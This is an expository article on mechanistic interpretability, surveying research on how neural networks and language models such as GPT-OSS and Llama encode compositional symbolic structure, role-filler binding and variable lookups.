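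The behaviour of neural networks is now enough to show that they can do long and exact symbolic work. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This statement, an algebraic counterpart of the better-known P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects any that breaks its formal rules.

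A correct proof looks the same whether it came from a system that follows logical rules exactly or from one that approximates them. Suppose a model gets each step of a 500-step proof right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Only about one attempt in 150 will be correct throughout. If the model makes 700 attempts and a checker rejects the incorrect ones, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is about 99%. That proof is exact even though the model only approximates the rules. A more reliable model would need fewer attempts, but it could still be approximating. Distinguishing an exact system from an approximate one requires evidence about what happens inside the model between one symbol and the next.

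## Do trained networks encode symbolic structure without being built to?

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested Smolensky's 1990 prediction that explaining what networks learn would require mathematics like his. Their networks ranged from small list-processors to large language models. They replaced the vectors that a trained network had computed from its input with vectors from a tensor product formula, then let the network finish its computation. Most of the networks still gave nearly the same answers. Nobody had designed them to use tensor products, so whatever structure the formula captured must have emerged during training.

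### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". Their running example is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and produces a vector of 64 numbers, which a decoder uses to write the reversed list. The researchers trained ten copies of the network on 50,000 lists of one to six letters, out of more than 320 million possible lists. All ten then reversed 5,000 new lists without a mistake, so the vector must encode which letters are in the list and their positions.

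DISCOVER tests a guess about how they do it.

1. *Choose fillers and roles.* The fillers here are the letters. For the roles, the researcher picks a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each letter. In a left-to-right scheme, the letters of Q M Z have the roles "first", "second" and "third".
2. *Fit the formula.* A training procedure looks for filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and a fixed vector b that bring W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. In this case the fillers and roles had 20 numbers each. Their products had 400, which W reduced to 64.
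3. *Substitute.* On new lists, the decoder receives the formula's vector in place of the encoder's. It keeps its old weights and gets no practice with the new vectors.
4. *Count.* The score is the share of lists for which the decoder writes the whole output correctly.

This test, unlike a probe, feeds the vectors to the network's own decoder, so a close approximation will still score badly if it lacks something the decoder needs.

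The formula could easily have failed. With left-to-right roles, for instance, it implies that

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z)

because Q-as-first and S-as-second cancel out, leaving V, M and Z in the right places. With right-to-left roles the same sum goes wrong, since Q is third from last in one list and second from last in another. Each role scheme thus makes predictions about how thousands of vectors relate to one another, and a network made of nonlinear parts has no obligation to satisfy any of them.

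### Comparing role schemes

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, using very similar networks that processed digits instead of letters. The four tasks were copying a list, reversing it, sorting it, and interleaving it, which means taking items alternately from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The scores, averaged over five copies of each network, show how much the choice of roles matters.

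| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Bidirectional | second from left and third from right | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Bag of words | present | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

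The pattern makes sense because a network reversing a list always outputs the last item first, however long the list is, so the decoder needs positions from the right. Copying favours positions from the left, and interleaving needs both. In the 2026 version with letters, bidirectional roles worked for all ten reversing networks, and the lowest score was 99.98%.

A bag of words gives every item the same role, so it amounts to the hypothesis that the vector has no structure. It fails completely on the three tasks where order matters, but does almost as well as anything else on sorting, where the order of the input doesn't affect the answer. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2018 that these networks learn to encode structure only when their task requires it.

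For the lists of letters, the bidirectional scheme fits better with 21 roles than the neighbours scheme does with 729, so a scheme doesn't win simply by having more numbers to adjust. A more serious concern than the number of roles is that bidirectional roles include all the information in the left-to-right and right-to-left ones, so they would also fit a network that only counted from the right. A good score therefore shows that the formula contains everything the decoder needs, but the formula may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether networks have tensor product structure at all, and they leave the exact roles for later.

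They also checked that the result was not peculiar to one design. They trained four kinds of network on copying, reversing and interleaving:

- multi-layer perceptrons, which take in the whole list at once;
- recurrent networks like the one above, which read it item by item;
- transformers, which keep one vector per letter;
- "bottleneck" transformers, whose decoder can see only the vector at the first position.

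They built the last design because an ordinary transformer can do these tasks with a single letter in each vector, so studying one would reveal little about how it packs several items into one vector. With bidirectional roles, the reversing bottleneck transformer had the lowest average score of the twelve combinations, at 0.973. The other eleven averaged above 0.99.

### When nobody knows the roles

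Some early results were failures. In 2018, no role scheme fitted a recurrent network that read and wrote its lists in both directions, although that network also did poorly at its own task, getting 83% of lists right. A more worrying result came from four published networks that turned English sentences into vectors. McCoy and colleagues found that, on most tests, a bag of words approximated these networks about as well as any structure did. The clearest exceptions were two networks designed around parse trees. For these two, a classifier that tested whether one sentence follows from another gave the same output for real and approximated vectors 67% and 76% of the time with tree-based roles, compared with 49% and 58% with a bag of words. No scheme was a good fit for Skip-thought, one of the other two networks.

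A poor fit can mean that there is no structure, or that the researcher has guessed the wrong roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, found a case where the roles were wrong. Their network translated commands into actions, so that "jump opposite left" became "turn left, turn left, jump", and it was right 98.47% of the time on new commands. The best hand-written role scheme scored 44.00%. They then trained a second network to assign each word one of 50 roles, without specifying what the roles should mean, and the score rose to 94.83%.

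People could make sense of the learned roles. The word "and" had its own role. Another role appeared only in commands containing "after", which reverses the order of the two halves. Others marked the last word in each half, where "twice" or "thrice" would stand if the command had one. Soulos and colleagues wrote these regularities as rules, which correctly predicted every role in 98.7% of new commands. But the same technique still gave no evidence of structure in the four sentence networks.

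Neither paper examined transformers, which usually spread a sentence over many vectors. Soulos and colleagues mention that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah studied one, Google's BERT, and found that positions in a tree fitted its single summary vector better than positions counted from the left or right.

### Sentence-final periods in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues used a large language model's vector for the final period to represent the whole sentence. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the period is the first token whose vector can contain information about the complete sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (GPT-OSS).

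The researchers first had to check that the period's vector contained the sentence. They trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding words from that vector alone, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders got every sentence right for every model and layer. They usually scored above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% on longer sentences with varying grammar.

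They then fitted the formula to the vectors and gave its approximations to the same decoders. When the formula used the roles "subject", "verb" and "object", the decoders still reconstructed every simple sentence, so they could tell "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain". For lists, approximations with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that used the preceding noun as each noun's role did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

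Linguists would expect a complex sentence such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" to have grammatical roles. But roles based on grammar fitted clearly worse than bidirectional ones, which just count words from each end. This may have been because the decoder was trained to write the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write out the parse tree. Word positions still fitted best. A period's vector seems to be more like a numbered list of words than the tree in a linguistics textbook. A numbered list is also a symbolic structure, but a much simpler one than Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

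These experiments also do not test the language model's own behaviour. The decoders were new networks, so their success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

In the next experiment, the language model GPT-OSS did the tasks itself. It solved arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. It scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives, and above 96% on every other task.

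McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of GPT-OSS's 24 layers and for its starting vectors. They kept the real vectors for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same in every prompt. For every token after that, they replaced the vector in each layer with the one given by that layer's formula. The model then wrote its answer as usual.

They compared schemes in which each vector holds only its own token with schemes in which it also holds all earlier tokens. They also compared general positions with task-specific ones, such as "second letter in the list x" or "adjective modifying the object". The most detailed scheme included all earlier tokens and used task-specific positions. Under this scheme, the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" holds five fillers, and the role of "spy" in that vector is roughly "subject noun, as seen from the object noun".

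This scheme came first on all six tasks. Its average score stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy, with the largest gap in arithmetic. It also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, but for syllogisms it had fewer than the second-place scheme (1,772 against 1,956). For code, even a version with 99 roles scored slightly higher than a general scheme with 1,329.

In the arithmetic experiment, the formula only adds up contributions from single tokens, so it has no separate term for an intermediate result such as −18, the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS evidently didn't need one and could calculate the answer while writing it. In normal operation, its vectors may well contain such results. The experiment shows that the symbolic part of the vectors is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the vectors contain nothing else.

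### Moving a word to another role

If a vector really is a sum of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the others alone. For the reversing network, replacing the third letter looks like this:

new vector = network's vector for Q M Z − formula's part for Z-as-third + formula's part for U-as-third

The edit shifts each of the 64 numbers by a specific amount, after which the decoder should write U M Q. Soulos and colleagues had introduced such edits with their command network, for example by replacing "opposite" with "around". In the 2026 experiments, the edits worked almost perfectly on the letter networks, and on the period decoders the edited vectors worked nearly as well as the unedited ones.

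McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and on average the output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time. Some edits replaced a filler. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role, which tests structure more directly. To edit "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the economists had been polite.

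| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 0.99 |
| Call the other function | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

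Nearly all of these are above the overall average, so some of the other types must have done worse. Moving a relative clause is demanding because it requires editing many pairs at once and changing the verb inside the clause from singular to plural to agree with its new noun.

To make an edit, the researchers changed every vector that should contain the word, including those of later tokens. Changing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing a filler, but much worse for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own position and spreads information about its place in the structure over the tokens that follow.

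Do these edits move a word within the grammar, or merely from one numbered slot to another? An ingenious control experiment used pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognized the librarian.
- The dancer recognized the *popular* tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. In one, the adjective moves out of a phrase attached to the subject and onto the object. In the other, it moves from the object into a phrase attached to it. If GPT-OSS only tracked word positions, the edit made for one sentence would work equally well on the other. When the task was to put these sentences into the present tense, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other.

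Most of the eight comparisons were about as clear, but those with relative clauses were less so. In the worst case, the edits worked 98% and 100% of the time on the right sentences, and 39% and 61% on the wrong ones. So GPT-OSS follows grammatical structure here, although word position, or some similarity between the roles, also seems to play a part. The edits cannot have worked by adjusting ready-made position vectors, because GPT-OSS has word order built into its attention calculation instead.

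### Pairs that the formula has not met

DISCOVER can succeed even when a network does no binding. The network might have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, the bulky alternative that McCoy and colleagues thought unlikely. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can reproduce these vectors, because W can store an independent vector for every pair.

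McCoy and colleagues confirmed the danger by building a network of exactly this kind, with a random vector for each pair of letter and position. The formula fitted it very well. To detect such networks, they left certain pairs out when fitting the formula, such as A in first place or C in third place. They then used the formula to predict the vector for A in first place from pairs with A in other places and pairs with other letters in first place. This is possible only if the network combines fillers and roles in a regular way. The formula failed completely on the network with random vectors but kept working on one built from real tensor products.

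The baseline was strict because it assumed that the decoder already knew which letters were present and had correctly placed those not in unseen pairs. If three of a list's six letters are in unseen pairs, the decoder still has to put three letters in three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this, so a guess is right one time in six. For n unseen pairs the chance is 1/n!, or 1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five.

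With larger numbers of unseen pairs, most networks did far better than this. Among the letter networks, only the transformer trained on interleaving failed to beat the baseline convincingly. The periods passed for all seven language models, except in some cases at the first layer. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic. In a preliminary arithmetic check with two unseen pairs, the formula got 43% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The reason is unclear. GPT-OSS may process numbers differently depending on their position, or ten digits may be too few for the formula to capture a general pattern.

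The test on periods worked only with an added penalty that made the formula use fewer dimensions for its fillers and roles. In the preliminary checks, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The need for a penalty does not make the result suspect, because the penalty makes the formula less likely to memorise pairs and cannot put regularities into a language model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using different pairs from those in the final test.

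The test measures something narrower than the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, because the pairs were new to the formula but not to the networks. McCoy and colleagues cite other experiments in which networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that training may organise the vectors for combinations the network has seen without preparing it for new ones. Early word-vector models illustrate this. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", but each word's vector was an entry in a table. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have put its vector in the right place. A network can therefore have systematic representations without being able to form new ones systematically.

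### Idealised vectors that work better than real ones

When the decoders reconstructed complex sentences from the periods, they were often more accurate with the formula's approximate vectors than with the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a decoder trained only on real vectors had an accuracy of 0.71 with real vectors and 0.96 with the approximations.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by saying that the real vectors have an imprecise symbolic structure. On their account, the decoder learns to rely on that structure and makes mistakes where it is imprecise. The formula produces vectors with a precise structure, so the mistakes mostly disappear. For example, suppose "cats" as the subject contributes (2.1, 0.9) to the vectors for two sentences and (1.8, 1.2) to the vector for a third. The fitted formula will use something like the average, (2, 1), for all three. McCoy and colleagues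 take the drop in mistakes as evidence for limitivism, the view that networks match symbol systems only approximately.

The explanation is plausible, since the decoder could hardly have learned to depend on a structure absent from its training data, but the gap could have other causes. The formula computes its vector from the actual words and their positions. If GPT-OSS's vector at the period no longer encodes "polite", the formula puts the word back, and the higher score partly reflects information that the researchers supplied. A period's vector also carries information for other purposes, such as predicting how the next sentence begins. That information is noise to a decoder that only recovers the words, so removing it would help even if the symbols were encoded perfectly.

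Two other findings suggest caution. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues noticed that classifiers trained on the approximations sometimes outperformed those trained on the original vectors. This happened with the four sentence networks, whose vectors showed little structure beyond a bag of words, so simplifying a vector can help even when it has little symbolic structure. GPT-OSS itself showed no comparable improvement when it had to work with idealised vectors. On syllogisms, it stayed within 2.36 points of its usual score despite having 24 points of room for improvement, though its errors there may come from faulty reasoning rather than blurred input.

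One could decide between these explanations by subtracting the formula's vector from the real one and examining the remainder. If editing the remainder changes how GPT-OSS treats the words, for instance by making it confuse similar nouns, then the symbols are approximate in the way limitivism requires. If the remainder carries unrelated information, the symbols may be exact and share the vector with that information.

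### How far the results reach

McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles themselves so that they could study how a network represents structure without also having to discover which structure it represents. As a result, the method works best where people already understand the task. Each of the six GPT-OSS tasks came from templates, and a short conventional program could solve any of them perfectly. Nobody can list in advance the roles in most ordinary text, such as a newspaper article, and a network may handle idioms, hints and half-finished thoughts by other means. The obvious next step is to learn the roles, as in the command network, but researchers have yet to show that this works for a large language model.

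The evidence for grammar is also weaker than the evidence for order. Word positions did better than the grammatical scheme on the periods and came close to it on GPT-OSS's three language tasks. On those tasks, the case for grammatical roles depends mostly on the control experiment with "popular", which covered two of the three. The researchers also assumed the same roles at every layer, which they think is unlikely to be right.

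The results also don't identify the kind of binding, because the formula covers all the major vector symbolic schemes. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their claim is about what the schemes share, which is that they multiply fillers with roles and add up the results. Zhang and McCoy derive several existing methods of interpreting networks from this shared structure.

McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky worked on all three papers on the method. Only part of the code was public when the 2026 paper came out, and the GPT-OSS experiments alone took more than 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, so repeating the work independently would be a substantial project. GPT-OSS is also the only language model whose own behaviour the researchers tested.

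By the causal definition of implementation, the edits are the strongest evidence. But they compare the network with a symbolic model only on the structure of the input and the final answer. A symbolic program for 7 + −6 × 3 multiplies first and then adds, and these experiments don't show whether GPT-OSS goes through corresponding steps. It could take a well-organised symbolic input and process it in a way that no set of rules describes.

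Researchers also don't know how the vectors come to have this structure. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks compute tensor products. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. In a transformer, any explanation will have to involve attention, because only attention can move information about "spy" from its own position into the vector for "poet".

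## How do language models keep track of what goes with what?

To represent that x is 7 and y is 4, or that the captain helped the baker rather than the reverse, a transformer has to use attention to bring the right pieces of information together. Since 2023, researchers have traced in some detail how this happens, mostly in short stories, lists and toy programs.

### Attention as a way to look things up

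Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work side by side. From every token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. Token s receives the weight

weight(s) = exp(q · kₛ / √d) / Σ_z exp(q · k_z / √d)

where q is the query, kₛ is the key of token s, d is how many numbers each of them has, and z runs over all the tokens that the head can see. The head then adds up the tokens' values in these proportions and writes the result into the vector it is updating. Hinton's GLOM used similar weights, but it averaged the same vectors that it compared. Separate keys and values let a head search for one thing and fetch another.

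A program might set x = 7 and y = 4 and then look up x. If a head in an early layer has copied "x" into the vector at 7 and "y" into the vector at 4, a later head can make its keys from the variable names and its values from the numbers. If the query for x scores 4 against the key at 7 and 0 against the key at 4, the attention weights are in the ratio e⁴ to 1, so about 98% of what the head retrieves comes from the 7. The same head would have retrieved the 9 if the program had set x to 9.

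Griffiths and colleagues observed that a computer looks up a variable in much the same way. But the computer reads exactly one location, whereas attention returns a mixture, which can be blurred.

Transformers can keep track of what goes with what, but their vectors may not act as symbols when they do. A vector that acts as a symbol should work the same way whatever content it is attached to. The model should be able to reuse it for new items, and it should point to information stored elsewhere.

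### Tags for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about where people live. One sentence might say that Alice lives in the capital city of France, and the next that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. Asked for Bob's city, the model should answer Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it marks each pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID:

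vector at a name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, 1 for Alice and France, and 2 for Bob and Thailand. The tags b(1) and c(1) are different vectors, but the model treats them as a match. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

This scheme binds by adding vectors. Adding failed for "cats chase dogs" because one vector had to hold the whole sentence. Here each token has its own vector, so a tag only has to mark which pair the token belongs to. If the model added all four vectors together, the tags would no longer help, because swapping France and Thailand would not change the total.

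To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags, c(2) − c(1), by averaging over many texts so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the vector at France and subtracted it from the vector at Thailand. If the tags do the binding, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30B correctly answered 99% of questions about the first person and 100% about the second. Afterward, it got 0% and 3% right. Exchanging the names' tags had the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, because the pairs matched again. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing.

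The tags work well as symbols by these tests. They don't depend on content, since one difference vector works for any country. The model also reuses them across tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, tags estimated from the same task gave 88%, tags from questions about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task with longer answers gave 47%. Larger models followed the scheme more closely, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

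Unlike ordinary symbols, the tags can be more or less similar to each other, so they would not count as symbols under Hinton's narrow 2023 definition. Weighted sums of tags also worked as tags, but the model confused the pairs when two tags were too close together.

### One prompt, token by token

The tags explain which items match but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed that route through Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. Their stories have two characters who cannot see what the other is doing. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:". The model handles it roughly as follows:

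1. *At "Carla" and "cup" in the story*, the vectors come to contain the marks "character 2" and "object 2", which record the order of appearance. Interventions locate these marks in layers 20 to 34.
2. *At "coffee"*, attention gathers copies of both marks. The vector also contains a mark of its own, "drink 2". All three are present by layers 33 to 38.
3. *At "Carla" and "cup" in the question*, the same two marks appear again, and attention copies them to the final colon by about layer 34.
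4. *At the colon*, a query made from "character 2" and "object 2" matches the key at "coffee". What the model fetches is the mark "drink 2", and not yet the word.
5. *Still at the colon*, between layers 52 and 56, "drink 2" serves as the next query. It matches "coffee" again, and this time the model fetches the word itself and can write it.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The information at the colon is the pointer, the matching copy at "coffee" is the address, and what the model retrieves is the payload.

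Their best evidence is an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is correct for neither of two stories. They wrote another story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so that the correct answer is tea. They copied the colon's vector from this story into the model's run on the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", because at that stage the vector contained only "drink 1", which is beer in the original story.

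A pointer formed in a story about tea can thus retrieve "beer" from a different story, so the pointer does not depend on the content it was formed with.

The model uses another lookback when the story says that one character can observe the other. If Carla can see Bob, she should know about the beer in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues tried to make the model answer as if Carla could see Bob by copying vectors from a story that says so into one that doesn't. Copying the vectors of the sentence about who sees whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, only copying both together worked. This is expected if a pointer and an address have to match, since changing only one breaks the link. It is less certain what the model fetches here, because stories with two characters don't allow enough different tests.

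The researchers used 80 stories for each experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. They found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, with only two characters, the marks only have to distinguish "first" from "second".

### Longer lists

Order turns out to be a poor address in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of words. They designed pairs of prompts in which different kinds of pointer would lead to different answers:

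| | Pairs, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the other prompt into the original, at a layer where the model had located the answer but not yet retrieved it. If the vector encodes "the second pair", the model should now output "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the output should be "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the output should be "pie". They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

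They found all three. Position alone decided the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the errors there landed on neighbouring pairs.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention can only look backwards. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the token "tea", but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to find a pointer to Tim at a later token, then use it to go back to his name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this pointer is not simply the answer by using a word, "cod", that was missing from the original prompt. Copying in the pointer to "cod" did not make the model say "cod", but copying the vector from one layer later, after the model had fetched the word, did.

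They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the entity in group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three pointers lead to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P with width σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref vary along the list. For Gemma-2-2B on one task, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used exact position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely. These scores compare averages over 150 interventions, so they don't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

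Two papers from 2026 support this picture. *Bucketing the Good Apples* also found, in Gemma-2-2B, that the positional account holds at the ends of a list but much less well in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separated information about order from information about the queried word in the space where attention compares queries with keys.

The positional pointer is the most symbol-like of the three, because it contains no information about the words, but it is also the least reliable in long lists. The lexical and reflexive pointers are more precise, but each is tied to a particular word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that adding up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one even more diffuse. They suggest this may be why language models tend to miss information in the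 middle of long texts.

### Changes to what goes with what

A symbolic program can also change a binding. Suppose a text places a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, and then gives an instruction to swap their contents. A program would normally update its record of both boxes immediately. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that four Gemma and Llama models leave the original bindings in place. When asked what Box R contains, the models redirect the lookup to the item first listed with Box S.

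In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads appears to hold the pointer, which gives the position of the answer rather than the object itself. The researchers replaced this group's attention pattern with the one from a prompt that had different objects and the answer in another position. This strongly raised the score of the original prompt's object in that position, but barely affected the score of the other prompt's answer.

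The next test was whether these heads find the place by matching tags. If they do, changing the tag in either the query or the keys should redirect attention, and changing both should cancel out. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the query redirected the strongest attention in 47% of cases, changing the keys in 31%, and changing both in 12%. The effects were much weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had the largest effect, and changing both did not cancel out. All four models may redirect a pointer, but the evidence for tag matching is clear only in Gemma-2-9B.

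Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found no complete, up-to-date record of the boxes' contents. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last token predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box being asked about. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in were less than 30% accurate, with chance at about 12%. The model appears to gather the relevant information only after it has processed the question.

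The model handles removals less precisely. After an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the jar as removed, which makes it less likely to mention the jar in any box. Erasing this mark at the word "jar" brought the jar back into the answer. The information that the jar was in Box 2 is also present, but erasing it at the box number didn't bring the jar back.

In the original test set, each object appeared in only one box, so this shortcut never caused an error. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which it should cause one. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

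| Situation | Question about | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Both boxes contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat is a debatable case, because a person might assume that the instruction named the wrong box by mistake, but the pill is a clear one. A symbolic instruction to remove something has two arguments, the object and the box, and here the model largely ignores the box. The mark can apply to any object, but the model attaches it to the object alone instead of to the object in a particular box. Erasing the mark corrected about three quarters of the pill errors in both models. Both models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better.

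### From words to variables and back

The pointers described so far lead to particular items. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for something closer to the variables in Marcus's argument, using a task like the one Marcus gave to infants. The prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", followed by an unfinished one, "li na". The words are arbitrary, so the model cannot rely on which ones usually go together. Llama-3-70B completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

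Yang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. At the second "ga", they attend to the first "ga" and copy its place in the example, not the word. The result amounts to a variable, A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each complete example, find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
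3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, and copy "li".

To separate variables from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but stood for a different variable, as in "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga". When they copied the output of the first two groups of heads from one prompt to the other, the model shifted towards the answer the other pattern required. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when nearly all were off.

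The variables were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups were most alike when the variable was the same, but also somewhat alike when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the content of an argument affects how well models judge its logic. They did not test whether the traces of the words influence the answers.

The result could also mean that the vector represents the whole pattern rather than a variable. The task had only two patterns, ABA and ABB, and the last word is always an A in the first and a B in the second. A vector that means "variable A" would therefore behave the same in these experiments as one that means "this is the ABA pattern". Both would be abstract, but only the first is a variable that could be used in other rules. Telling them apart would require patterns in which the same variable appears in different places.

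### How models learn to bind

Large language models are too expensive to retrain many times, so researchers study learning in small ones. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a variable to a number or to another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the last line names w, the answer is 2. Other lines don't affect the answer and are included as distractions.

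The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. It then learned that the answer often appears in the first line or two, and its accuracy jumped to 56%. Much later, it learned to follow the chain of variables, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues traced the chain by changing the number at its start and copying the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, the number moves from the 2 in the first line to the "k" in j = k, then to the "j" in w = j, and finally to the question. This model therefore fills in values as it reads, whereas the larger models do so only when asked about a box. The variable's name and its number occupy different parts of the vector. Swapping only the number's part changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name's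 part did so in 87%. One head helped with both the second and third steps of a chain, so the model can use the same head for different variables.

But the model kept its early shortcut. When the answer is in the first line, it often moves the number straight to the end of the prompt without following the chain. A symbolic program that follows chains would match the model's answers almost perfectly but describe its internal steps correctly for only some inputs.

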